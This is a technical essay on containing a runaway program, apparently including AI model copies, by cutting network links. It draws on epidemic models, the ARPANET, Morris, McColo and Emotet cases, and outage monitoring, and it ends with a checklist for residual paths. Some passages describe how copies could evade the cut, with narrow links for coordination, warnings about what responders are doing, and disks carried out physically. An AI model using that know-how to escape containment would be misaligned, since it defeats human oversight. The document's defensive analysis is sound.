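Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in air travel. After H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico in 2009, air traffic to and from the country fell by about 40 percent. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, simulated the pandemic with and without this drop and found that it delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average. A 90 percent reduction would have delayed it by about two weeks. Their infection data imply that cases doubled roughly every four days, and with that doubling time the formula comes close to both results. It predicts a delay of about 3 days for the 40 percent reduction and 10 to 13 days for the 90 percent reduction, depending on whether the baseline is normal travel or the reduced travel that actually occurred.

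The rule that each halving of traffic delays spread by one doubling time underestimates the effect of the strictest restrictions. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* cites a simulation in which blocking 80, 90 and 99 percent of travel delayed the export of a case by 5.3, 11.7 and 131.7 days. Under the rule, going from 90 to 99 percent should add a little over three doubling times, or perhaps ten days. It added 120, probably because the outbreak in the source country stopped growing before an infected traveller got out. Closing the last few links could give a responder a similar extra delay if the system runs out of machines to infect on its own side of the cut.

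Travel restrictions can make a disease die out near its source if each infected region infects, on average, fewer than one other region before its own outbreak ends. In a model by Bajardi and colleagues, the average stayed well above one unless travel almost ceased or the disease was barely contagious, because a few airports have so many connections. A program is harder to contain than influenza because an infected computer doesn't recover until someone cleans it.

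A cut can come too late, as the Wuhan travel ban of 23 January 2020 did. The virus had already reached many other cities. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* cites an estimate that 130 cities had a better than even chance of importing a case from Wuhan in the three weeks before the ban. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated that the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days.

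The ban helped other countries more at first. About 86 percent of the cases exported from China had come from Wuhan, and the ban reduced exports by 77 percent. Exports rose again within weeks as outbreaks grew in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. A responder who isolates the data centre where a worm started may see the same pattern.

Chinazzi and colleagues found that travel restrictions worked much better when combined with measures that slowed transmission. In their model, with travel to and from mainland China cut by 90 percent, other countries still detected 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. When transmission was also reduced by a quarter, this fell to five. For a program, the equivalent is to patch or switch off machines in the source region while the cut is in place. If this raises the doubling time from 6 hours to 12, the same 99 percent cut delays the program's spread by 80 hours.

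Some later evidence is more favourable to border controls. *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19* (2022) compared 165 countries and found that early controls delayed the first peak by an average of five weeks. The controls included screening and quarantine as well as closed borders, and governments that imposed them early may also have acted sooner at home. The finding is still consistent with the models, which show the value of acting before the first case arrives.

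### Large files and short messages

A small program takes far less time to send over a link than a large one. Epidemic models leave out this difference because they treat every traveller alike. The one-terabyte model file described earlier would take 93 days to send at 1 megabit per second. The table gives the time needed to send files of different sizes, ignoring lost packets and signal travel time.

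| What is sent | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 1 kilobyte | Under 1 millisecond | 8 milliseconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Small worm | 1 megabyte | 0.08 seconds | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Large software package | 1 gigabyte | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Large AI model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 25 years |

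When capacity is the bottleneck, the delay formula no longer applies. A 1-megabit-per-second link can carry at most about four complete one-terabyte copies a year, however fast the process grows in Frankfurt. A million copies there can't send a terabyte through the link any faster than one can, and if they all try at once without coordinating, they may interfere with each other so much that none of them finishes.

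There are several ways around this limit. A hundred narrow paths could carry as much as one path of 100 megabits per second, which would cut the time to 22 hours. A smaller version of the model might do the job well enough. A passenger carrying a one-terabyte disk on an eight-hour flight moves data at an average of 278 megabits per second. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, servers in both regions may already have copies, in which case only the instructions have to cross.

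A narrow path is also more than enough for running copies to coordinate. At 1 megabit per second, it carries more than 10 gigabytes a day, or thousands of books' worth of text. Agents could use it to divide up tasks, report results and warn each other about what responders are doing, and quorum votes would get through as well.

Joint training falls in between. With the 4-bit compression described earlier, the sites would need about five and a half hours to send one full set of changes to a 5-billion-parameter model at 1 megabit per second, which is slow but possible. For a trillion-parameter model it would take 46 days, so two groups of agents could work together over the leftover link, but training a large model together over it would be impractical.

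## Past attempts to stop programs by disconnection

Disconnection can fail even when responders cut every link. In 1980, a runaway process disabled a national network for hours, even though the machine where it started was already offline. In later cases, responders disconnected the right machines and the harm stopped, but it usually returned within weeks or months.

### Three routing updates on the ARPANET

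On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, became unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981) explained the failure in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*. The network's switching computers, called IMPs, did the job that routers do today. Each IMP regularly sent out an update on the state of its lines, and the others passed it on until every IMP had a copy.

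Each update carried a sequence number from 0 to 63, after which the count went back to 0. An IMP accepted an update only if it was later than the last one it had accepted from the same source. Because the count wrapped around, the engineers needed a special definition of "later". Update $n$ was later than update $m$ if either of these was true:

- $n > m$ and $n - m \le 32$
- $n < m$ and $m - n > 32$

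This normally works. Update 2 is later than update 62, for example, because the difference is 60 and the count must have wrapped around. But on that day, three updates from a single machine, IMP 50, were in the network at the same time, numbered 8, 40 and 44:

- 40 was later than 8, because 40 − 8 = 32.
- 44 was later than 40, because 44 − 40 = 4.
- 8 was later than 44, because 44 − 8 = 36.

An IMP that held update 8 therefore replaced it with 40 and sent 40 to all its neighbours. It then did the same with 44, and then with 8 again. The engineers found the updates waiting in memory in this repeating order. The IMPs used so much processing time and memory on them that they could no longer exchange the short messages that test whether a line works, so they marked their lines as down.

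Rosen's explanation is that faulty hardware corrupted one update twice. In binary, 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000, so each number is the previous one with a single 1 changed to 0. Both IMP 50 and one of its neighbours had been malfunctioning.

IMP 50 was off the network throughout the outage. This made no difference because the other machines kept its updates in circulation. The engineers also restarted several IMPs in their own building. These worked well until the engineers reconnected them and their neighbours sent them the bad updates again. Splitting the network in half would probably not have helped either, since all three updates could have kept circulating in both halves.

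Within an hour, the engineers worked out that they could restore the network with a patch that made every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. But most IMPs had no staff on site, and the engineers could control them only through the failing network. Distributing a patch, which normally took minutes, could take three or four hours in these conditions.

According to Rosen, restarting all the IMPs at the same moment would have cleared the problem instantly, because no machine would have had a bad update left to pass on. Disconnection could also have cleared it, without perfect timing, but someone at every site would have had to isolate the IMP, restart it and keep it isolated until all the others were free of bad updates.

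### The Xerox worms

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 computers shared a local network. The worms were harmless programs that ran on idle machines. The copies on different machines, called segments, sent each other status reports. If one segment stopped reporting, the others treated it as dead and loaded a replacement onto another idle machine.

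One night, the researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. They suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted. Each new machine crashed soon after loading it, which left the worm one copy short, so it kept searching for another machine. When someone restarted a crashed machine, the worm soon loaded itself onto it and crashed it again. Nobody knew which machines still held working copies, and some were in locked rooms.

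Shoch and Hupp had built an emergency stop into their worm program. When they used it, a separate control program sent a special packet to stop every segment. All worm activity ceased, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. Like any remote kill switch, the packet needed a working network.

Cutting a network link can even make such a worm grow. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone disconnects the repeater in the middle, each segment treats the other as dead and starts a replacement. There are now two worms of two segments each, and when the repeater is reconnected, they occupy twice as many machines as intended.

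The researchers made the worms more stable partly by having a segment shut itself down if it repeatedly had trouble receiving reports, much as a program might stop when its lease expires. They also wrote a monitoring program that could shrink or stop a worm that grew past a set limit. The worms then ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, and one ran for more than a month.

### The Morris worm

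On 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began spreading across the internet. It got into machines by exploiting flaws in a mail program and a user-lookup program, and by guessing passwords. It infected the same machines repeatedly and used up their computing time, but it destroyed no files.

A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers, or roughly 2 to 5 percent of the internet. Popular accounts often give a higher figure of 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's investigative office, traced this higher figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT. Someone had applied that percentage to the whole internet, which had about 60,000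 computers, although other sites had different shares of vulnerable machines.

The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) includes an hour-by-hour chronology of the worm, compiled from the accounts of people who fought it. Many sites disconnected. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, did so at 4:48 am Eastern time on 3 November. At about 10 am, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory disconnected, and the Department of Energy advised disconnecting its seven ARPANET machines. At 11:30 am, the Defense Communications Agency closed the bridges that carried mail between the ARPANET and MILNET, the military's unclassified network. It reopened them the next morning.

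The results depended on whether the worm was already inside. The Army laboratory, where the worm had attacked only one or two machines, concluded by noon that its network was clean. At Livermore, which was already infected, staff repaired the mail program on one machine and reconnected the machine as a test, but the worm infected it again. The worm probably used the flaw in the user-lookup program, which researchers at Berkeley identified about an hour and a half later. Closing the mail bridges came too late to protect MILNET, because the worm had entered a machine at the Army laboratory shortly before midnight.

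Disconnection also slowed the repair. Berkeley posted its first fix at 6 am on Thursday, but MIT did not receive it until after 10, and Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, did not receive it until that afternoon at the earliest. A warning sent from Harvard at 3:34 am took 26 hours to reach MIT, which is in the same city. In an analysis included in the National Computer Security Center proceedings, Mark Eichin of MIT wrote that many sites had first reacted by shutting off mail. The worm kept spreading by its other methods, while news of how to stop it did not get through. GAO also found that disconnecting worked in the short run but impeded communication about fixes.

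Disconnection caused only part of the delay. Worm traffic was also clogging the network, and many administrators did not know whom to call. Researchers got around some of the gaps by telephone and through USENET, a system of public discussion boards, though some sites had disabled USENET too. People at the meeting recommended setting up a bank of telephone lines to broadcast news and fixes in future emergencies.

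By Friday evening, about two days after the outbreak began, administrators had removed the worm from most sites by patching and cleaning machines, largely thanks to programmers at universities. The worm was still active early on Saturday, when the Army laboratory caught a live copy on a protected machine it had put online as a trap.

### How fast and how widely filters have to act

In July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Some administrators blocked its traffic by hand, which protected parts of the internet but did not stop the worm. Two years later, *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues) used simulations to find out how quickly and on how many networks an automatic system would have to block such a worm.

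Their simulated internet had 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses. Each infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it reached. If $i$ is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, $N$ the number of vulnerable machines and $r$ the number of attempts per second, the worm grows on average according to

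$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i(1-i), \qquad \beta = \frac{rN}{2^{32}}$$

With these numbers, $\beta$ is about 0.00084 per second. At the start of the outbreak, an infected machine therefore takes about $1/\beta$ seconds, or 20 minutes, to find a victim.

Moore and colleagues compared two ways of blocking the worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, which is like disconnecting them one by one. Content filtering blocks any packet that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. They aimed to limit the worm to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Because chance events early on can make a worm spread much faster than average, they required this result in 95 percent of runs.

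In the first scenario, every uninfected machine on the internet took part in the blocking. Blacklisting then had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection. An infected machine needed that long to find a victim, so with a longer delay each one would infect more than one other before it was blocked. Content filtering could wait two hours, because detecting one copy was enough to block all the others. Against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, the limits fell to 3 minutes for blacklisting and 18 minutes for content filtering, even with a looser goal of 10 percent infected.

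The researchers then tested content filtering by only some networks, using a map of the 11,582 autonomous systems visible in 2001 and a two-hour reaction time. When three-quarters of the customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, the original worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by large carriers was much more effective because they could also filter traffic passing between other networks. When the 20 best-connected networks took part, the worm reached only a minority of vulnerable machines, and with 40 it reached less than 5 percent.

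Filtering by the 100 best-connected networks was not enough to contain faster worms. When the worm tried 100 addresses a second, infections reached at least 18 percent, even with a reaction time of less than a second. The worm spread through the unfiltered paths, although the filters covered 99.7 percent of the paths between autonomous systems and 98.9 percent of those between vulnerable machines.

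A real response would probably go worse than the simulated one. The simulated filters recognised the worm perfectly, and the worm never changed its code to evade them. It also found open paths by trying addresses at random rather than searching for them. The simulation supports acting automatically and enlisting carriers first. After Code Red, most of the affected machines went unpatched for 16 days, so administrators had little hope of containing a similar worm by hand in two hours.

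### McColo and the spam botnets

By 2008, botnets were sending much of the world's spam. Several of the largest kept their control servers at McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California. A Washington Post reporter showed evidence of what McColo's customers were doing to its two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, and both disconnected McColo on 11 November. The disconnection required only these two companies to cooperate and did not need a court order.

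Spam fell around the world almost immediately. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* noted reports of drops from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus, which maintains lists of spam sources, itself saw a drop of about 60 percent, and Google's *2008* (2009) put it at 70 percent. The lowest figures probably came from mail providers that counted spam only after blocklists had removed messages from known infected machines. These providers had never counted most of the botnets' output, so they saw little change when it stopped.

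*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Before the disconnection, the provider rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because their recipients didn't exist. Afterwards, it rejected about 50,000 a day. Ordinary email stayed at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so a general fault in the mail system is unlikely to explain the drop.

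The infected machines kept running after the cut. A week later, the security company FireEye (2008) counted more than 450,000 internet addresses trying to contact the disconnected servers of Srizbi, then the largest spam botnet. The cut had stopped the spam, but the program on each machine could start sending it again as soon as it received new instructions.

On 15 November, McColo bought a connection from a reseller that used a third carrier, Telia. Telia cancelled it within hours, but Spamhaus reported that the bots had already begun sending spam again.

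Srizbi also had a fallback method for finding new servers. Researchers at FireEye blocked it for about two weeks, then stopped because they could no longer afford to, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). Srizbi's operators set up new servers, mostly in Estonia. About 100,000 infected machines could reach them for some 13 hours before responders disconnected those servers too. Rustock, another botnet that had lost its servers at McColo, was back before the end of November. A third, Mega-D, was sending large volumes of spam by 8 December, according to Dark Reading's *Mega-D Botnet Returns After McColo Shutdown* (2008).

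Total spam volume recovered more slowly. In December, Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) cited two estimates, one putting spam at less than half of its earlier level and the other at about two-thirds. Google found that spam had risen 156 percent between November and late January. After a 70 percent drop, that would be about 77 percent of the old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported a complete recovery by the second half of March, so the cut had reduced spam worldwide for about four months.

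The drop in spam lasted longer in some places than in others. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) found that a company in Tokyo was still receiving only about half its peak volume of spam more than six months after the disconnection, while spam at a research network site had almost returned to its earlier level by April.

Srizbi never fully recovered. Mori and colleagues, who could recognise its messages by unusual packet settings, had estimated that it had 210,000 to 275,000 active machines a day in April 2008 by comparing the addresses seen at two sites. On a link between Japan and the United States, the main version of Srizbi disappeared on the day of the cut and did not return during the next five months of measurements. A newer version reappeared after about two weeks but never became as widespread. Srizbi's share of the Tokyo company's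 spam fell from 30–45 percent to 2–8 percent. Microsoft may have contributed to the decline by adding Srizbi to its malware removal tool in February 2009.

Spam recovered anyway because spammers moved to other botnets. Cutwail, which had hardly depended on McColo, sent more spam after the shutdown and had probably picked up some of its rivals' customers, according to Sophos. The cut was therefore a lasting success when measured by the number of machines in Srizbi, even though it reduced spam only temporarily.

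A smaller disconnection may have had a longer effect. The Bobax botnet relied on one legitimate hosting company, which disabled all of the botnet's control servers on 18 December 2008. Sophos had seen no spam from Bobax since then, but considered it too early to declare the botnet dead.

### Emotet and later takedowns

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and became a service that installed other criminals' malware on its victims' computers. It infected more than 1.6 million computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) reported that its operators used several hundred servers around the world, partly so that the network would survive a takedown. Unlike the botnets controlled through McColo, Emotet did not depend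 on a single hosting provider. Investigators spent nearly two years mapping its servers, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021).

On 26 January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers and redirected the infected computers to machines run by the police. This cut the criminals off but left the police connected to the victims' computers. On 25 April, the authorities uninstalled the malware en masse. If they had only disconnected the servers, the infected computers would have kept looking for new servers, as computers infected with Srizbi did.

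Some leftover Emotet emails circulated for a few weeks after the takedown. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) then reports no new activity until 15 November 2021, when emails began spreading the malware again. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* put the gap at almost ten months. By March 2022, the botnet had about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022). That is about 8 percent of the earlier total, which covers a longer period.

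The police had removed Emotet from victims' computers, but its return shows that somebody still had the program or the code to rebuild it. Emotet also went quiet without a takedown. ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* reported that detections dropped off in July 2022 and resumed in early November. If police had cut some of its network links that July, they might have wrongly taken credit for the pause.

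Two takedowns in May 2025 had similarly temporary effects. Microsoft and several governments seized or blocked about 2,300 domain names used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Microsoft had counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the preceding two months. The operators started rebuilding almost at once, and by July the security company Trend Micro found that the number of accounts Lumma targeted was close to its usual level. Also in May, an international police operation disabled the servers of DanaBot, which had infected more than 300,000 computers. Researchers found a new version of DanaBot in use in November.

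### Outcomes compared

The table leaves out *Internet Quarantine*, which was a simulation. "Halted" means that the harmful activity stopped, though most of the botnet programs kept running on infected machines.

| Case | What responders did | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET, 1980 | Restarted a few machines in isolation, then patched all of them | Isolation failed; the patch eradicated the bad updates | Permanently |
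| Xerox worm | Sent a stop message over the working network | Halted | Permanently, for that worm |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Disconnected sites and closed the ARPANET–MILNET mail bridges, then patched and cleaned machines | Contained at some sites by disconnection; eradicated at most sites by patching and cleaning | Disconnections lasted from hours to days; most sites were clean after two days |
| McColo, 2008 | Cut one hosting company's connections | Halted spam from several botnets | Two weeks to a month for the botnets that returned; about four months for total spam |
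| Bobax, 2008 | Disabled all control servers at one company | Halted | No return seen by early 2009 |
| Emotet, 2021 | Took over the servers, then uninstalled the program | Halted, then removed from victims' computers, but not eradicated | Almost ten months |
| Lumma, 2025 | Seized or blocked domain names | Disrupted, but not fully halted | About two months |
| DanaBot, 2025 | Disabled servers | Halted | About six months |

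## Checking that the links are down

Researchers monitor the whole internet for countries and networks that lose their connection, usually without equipment inside them. One of the main systems is Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), run by a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A responder who has just isolated a region can use IODA's public data. But the team built IODA to detect when many people lose service, whereas a responder needs to know whether even one path still works.

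### Three signals visible from outside

IODA's BGP signal comes from collectors, machines that store the route announcements they receive from many networks. If a region's operators withdraw their routes, its addresses disappear from the collected data within minutes. The signal barely changes during a shutdown like Iran's in January 2026, in which routers discarded traffic but about 98 percent of the country's address space stayed announced. Madory (2026), in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, explains that a government might prefer this method because it can still give selected users full access. If Iran had withdrawn its routes, the whole country would have been unreachable, as Egypt was in 2011.

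Accidents can produce the same pattern. When a cyclone hit Vanuatu in March 2023, replies to probes dropped sharply but the announcements did not change, according to APNIC's *IODA* (2024). The operators probably kept their core equipment running while their customers lost service.

Active probing means sending short messages called pings to addresses in the region and counting the replies. A reply proves that messages can travel both ways. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the machine may be off, a firewall may be discarding pings, or the path may work in only one direction. Mobile phones rarely answer pings, so when Pakistan shut down its mobile networks on election day in February 2024, the probing signal fell too little to trigger an alert.

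Pings can also fail while other traffic gets through. In *Understanding Partial Reachability in the Internet Core*, Baltra, Saluja and colleagues (2026) report that most or all of China seemed to stop answering outside pings on eight occasions in 2017. They found no reports of trouble from network operators and concluded that web traffic had probably continued. A responder who had just tried to cut China's links could have mistaken any of these episodes for success.

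The third signal is background traffic. A network telescope is a large set of unused addresses whose operator records whatever arrives. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so the traffic comes mostly from infected computers, network scanning and misconfigured software. If a region's machines stop appearing among the senders, they have probably lost their outbound connection. Because a telescope doesn't need to reply, it can reveal a path that works only outward, which a ping would miss. But some places, such as Vanuatu, send too little of this traffic to measure, and the same might be true of a single well-maintained data centre.

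### How IODA combines them

*Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how IODA measures each signal and when it issues an automatic alert. A block here is a group of 256 neighbouring addresses.

| Signal | What IODA counts | How often | Alert when the count falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGP | Blocks whose routes are visible to at least half of the networks that send the collectors a nearly full list | Every 5 minutes | 99 percent of the median for the past 24 hours |
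| Active probing | Blocks that appear active, out of about 4.2 million probed worldwide | Every 10 minutes | 80 percent of the median for the past 7 days |
| Telescope | Different addresses sending background traffic | Every 5 minutes | 25 percent of the median for the past 7 days |

IODA raises an alert after even a small drop in BGP routes, because the number of routes barely changes on a normal day. Background traffic varies much more, so IODA raises an alert only when that traffic falls by three-quarters.

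When several signals drop together, IODA multiplies their outage scores, since simultaneous false alarms are unlikely. The team adds an event to its own list only if at least two signals drop at the same time, or if one drops and an outside source confirms the outage. It also looks for similar drops in unrelated countries, which would suggest a fault in IODA's equipment. Since 2022, IODA has displayed data on the use of Google's services, but the data arrive at least two hours late and are more useful for confirming an outage than for detecting one.

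An alert is weak evidence of a complete cut. If a region normally has 1,000 active blocks, the probing alert goes off when 799 are still active. A responder should check the counts and investigate any above zero, though the investigation may not settle whether the cut is complete. During Iran's shutdown, about 3 percent of the usual activity remained, and *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* gives measurement error and real connections for approved users as two likely explanations.

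The ten-minute interval is another limitation. A link that opens for two minutes between probes can carry 1.5 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second.

IODA's list of events also has large gaps. *Gaps in the Record* (Cheek, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) compared it with shutdowns recorded by Access Now, a digital rights organisation. Access Now reported nationwide shutdowns in 34 countries in 2024, and IODA's list had a matching event for only seven of them. In some cases the signals had dropped but nobody had recorded the event, and in others the signals had hardly moved. The telescope has also become less informative. It showed a visible drop in 96 percent of the matched shutdowns from 2018 to 2021, but in only 54 percent from 2022 to 2024. The team switched telescopes in between, which may explain part of the decline.

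### What Cloudflare adds

Cloudflare delivers web pages for many other companies, so it can measure the requests that people actually make. It operates in more than 100 countries and connects with more than 10,000 networks, according to Wired's *Welcome to the Era of Internet Blackouts*. Its public service, Cloudflare Radar, checks for large departures from expected traffic, and staff verify the events on its outage list.

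Cheek and colleagues found that Cloudflare's traffic from two Senegalese providers fell almost to zero in the summer of 2023, while IODA's BGP and probing signals for the country did not visibly change. One of the two, Sudatel, had only 10 or 11 blocks that answered IODA's probes, compared with about 540 for the country's largest provider.

Cloudflare can measure only traffic that reaches its own network. If the Frankfurt and Virginia copies send messages directly to each other, those messages never appear in Cloudflare's data. A lack of web requests from a region suggests that people there are offline, but a program with its own connection may still be sending messages.

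Outage monitors often disagree. Künzig, Vollhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Stitching the Internet's Blind Spots*, compared three lists of outages from 2024 and found that 81 percent of IODA's events were on neither of the other two. Cloudflare's hand-checked list had the most overlap, with 55 percent of its events on at least one other list. But nearly all of those matches were with a list of more than eight million events, so some were probably coincidences.

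### Islands and peninsulas

Most outage monitors classify a network as either up or down. Baltra and colleagues argue that many networks are neither, and they start by defining the internet's core as the public addresses that can connect, in both directions, with more than half of all the active ones. As with a quorum, requiring a majority means that there can be only one core. They then distinguish three conditions:

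- In an outage, the computers are off.
- An island is a group of addresses cut off from the core, whose computers are on and can still reach each other.
- A peninsula is a group of addresses that can reach some parts of the core but not others.

A responder who tries to isolate a region may leave it connected by missing a single link. From outside, a fully isolated region looks exactly like one with an outage, because nothing responds in either case.

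The earlier example of a relay in São Paulo also shows how a peninsula can mislead an observer. The São Paulo network exchanges traffic with the networks in Virginia and Frankfurt, but has no contract to carry traffic between them. An observer in Virginia probes Frankfurt, gets no reply and reports that Frankfurt is offline. An observer in São Paulo reaches both networks. Both have measured correctly, but there is no partition, because the relay in São Paulo can pass messages between Virginia and Frankfurt. Ten more observers in Virginia would get the same result as the first.

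Two networks can be cut off from each other over one of the internet's two address systems, IPv4 and IPv6, while still connected over the other, so a responder has to test both. In 2009, customers of two large carriers, Hurricane Electric and Cogent, could not reach each other over IPv6, the newer system. They still couldn't in 2025, although their IPv4 connections worked normally.

Baltra and colleagues looked for peninsulas in data from six sites that probe about five million blocks every 11 minutes. If $O$ is the set of sites with a valid result for a block, and $O^{up}$ the set that could reach it, the block is on a peninsula when

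$$0 < |O^{up}| < |O|$$

At least one site reached the block and at least one did not. To find islands, the researchers looked for sites that could reach fewer than half of the blocks they tested. This method misses islands that contain none of the sites.

In late 2017, the average block spent about 0.075 percent of its time in an outage and about the same on a peninsula, although the paper's abstract calls peninsulas more common than outages. Most peninsulas were brief, and about 7 percent of them accounted for 90 percent of total peninsula time. Islands were rarer, with 23 at the six sites in three years.

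The researchers checked the peninsulas they had detected against a separate system with 171 sites. Their method found 94 percent of the peninsulas in the comparison. Between 42 and 82 percent of its detections were correct, depending on how the researchers treated cases in which only one site had failed to get through.

APNIC's *Understanding Partial Reachability in the Internet Core* (2026), a summary by Baltra, says that three well-chosen observers can be enough for reliable detection. The evidence is that any three of the six sites gave about the same estimate of how common peninsulas are. Showing that a particular region is isolated is harder. In October 2017, a site in Los Angeles could reach 1,716 blocks in Poland for three hours when the other five sites could not. The working path ran through a different carrier. Three sites chosen at random from the six would have had a 50 percent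 chance of leaving out Los Angeles, and the blocks would then have seemed completely offline.

### Why a missing path is hard to prove

One delivered message proves that a path exists. A failed test shows only that one path did not carry one kind of message at one moment. Repeating the test helps, up to a point. If a path is open for a fraction $p$ of the time, the chance that $n$ tests at random moments all fail is

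$$(1-p)^n$$

This falls below 5 percent when $p$ is more than about $3/n$. After 300 failed tests, a responder can be about 95 percent confident that the path is open less than 1 percent of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. The tests provide no information about a path that nobody thought to try.

Many of the most likely remaining paths, including the private lines described earlier, leave no public trace. Machines with private addresses can't receive probes from the public internet. Iran's domestic network used such addresses, and Madory says he and a colleague needed access to servers inside the country to map it in 2012.

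A satellite terminal's traffic may join the internet at a ground station in another country, so monitors may not count it as coming from the isolated region. Finding the terminals on the ground is difficult even for a government. Starlink, a satellite internet service, has worked in Iran without a licence for more than three years, despite a law that can punish its use with death. Network monitoring also cannot detect data that someone carries on a disk.

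### A checklist for residual paths

A responder should also run each of the electronic tests below before the cut, because a failed test is evidence that a link is down only if the test worked beforehand. Running the same tests between two connected regions during the cut will show whether the test equipment still works.

1. Put observers on both sides of the cut, and in any third region that could relay messages. This guards against a faulty monitor or a peninsula, and observers inside can see activity that outsiders can't. During Uganda's shutdown in January 2026, Cloudflare's traffic from the country fell effectively to zero, but about 1 gigabit per second still passed through the domestic exchange point, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). The observers also need a way to compare results. They can read them out over a telephone line, but that line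 is itself a link and someone has to supervise it.

2. Test each direction separately. Send numbered messages from Frankfurt and have the Virginia observer record any that arrive, without replying, then do the same in reverse. This can reveal a one-way path, which a program could use to leak data or receive instructions. It adds a lot of confidence about the paths tested and none about the others.

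3. Inspect the physical ports. In a data centre, technicians can compare every port with the list of links and unplug any cable they can't identify. For one building, this is probably the strongest check of all, because it can find links that nobody listed. It is impractical for a continent, and it won't find a modem hidden inside a server unless someone opens the case.

4. Monitor radio transmissions. Receivers in and around the building can pick up mobile modems, wireless bridges and some satellite terminals. A detected signal is a reason to search, but silence is only moderate evidence. A terminal may transmit briefly, in a narrow beam aimed at the sky, and one that only receives may give off almost nothing.

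5. Send test messages over every known type of channel, including private lines, mobile roaming, satellite services, cloud companies' internal networks and relays in other countries. Use the same kinds of traffic as the program, since a firewall may treat them differently from pings. Someone should also try to carry a disk past the guards. These tests check whether the cut works in practice, but they cover only the channels that the responder has thought of.

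In the earlier example of 40 links, each with a 98 percent chance of being listed, the responder's list had a 45 percent chance of being complete. If an inspection finds three-quarters of any missing links, the chance that none remains undiscovered rises to

$$(1 - 0.02 \times 0.25)^{40} \approx 0.82$$

A second check that is equally good and fully independent raises it to about 95 percent. A second check adds much less if it misses the same links as the first. For example, port inspections and radio monitoring will both miss a disk carried in a bag, however often the responder repeats them.

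## Checking that the process has stopped

A complete cut also removes the connection that a responder would normally use to check on the process. Before the cut, an engineer in Virginia could log in to the Frankfurt machine, list its running programs and read its logs. Afterwards, she gets no reply, whether or not the process is still running.

If an operator cuts the links completely and then hears nothing from the system, the silence is not evidence that it has stopped, because she would hear nothing even if a copy were still running. Silence is evidence only if a running copy could get a message past the cut. Suppose she thinks a copy is equally likely to be running or stopped, and that a running copy would have had a 20 percent chance of getting out a message she could detect. Silence then lowers the probability that the copy is running from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

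### Slow nodes and dead nodes

Nodes in a distributed system have a milder form of this problem even when all the links work. If one node sends another a request and gets no reply, the second node may have crashed, or it may just be busy. If a working node always replies within two seconds, three seconds of silence means the node has crashed. Without a limit on the delay, the first node can't tell, however long it waits. Cutting a node's links delays its replies for as long as the cut lasts, so silence during that time doesn't show that the node has stopped.

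*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers nodes that each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on one of the two values. The nodes have no synchronised clocks, and nothing limits how slowly they run or how long a message takes, although every message eventually arrives. The paper proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions if even one node might stop without warning.

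The proof has two steps. Call the system undecided while both outcomes are still possible.

1. Some starting state is undecided. Otherwise, every starting state would have a fixed outcome, and two states that differ in only one node's value would have different outcomes. If that node died immediately, the other nodes couldn't tell the two states apart and would decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.
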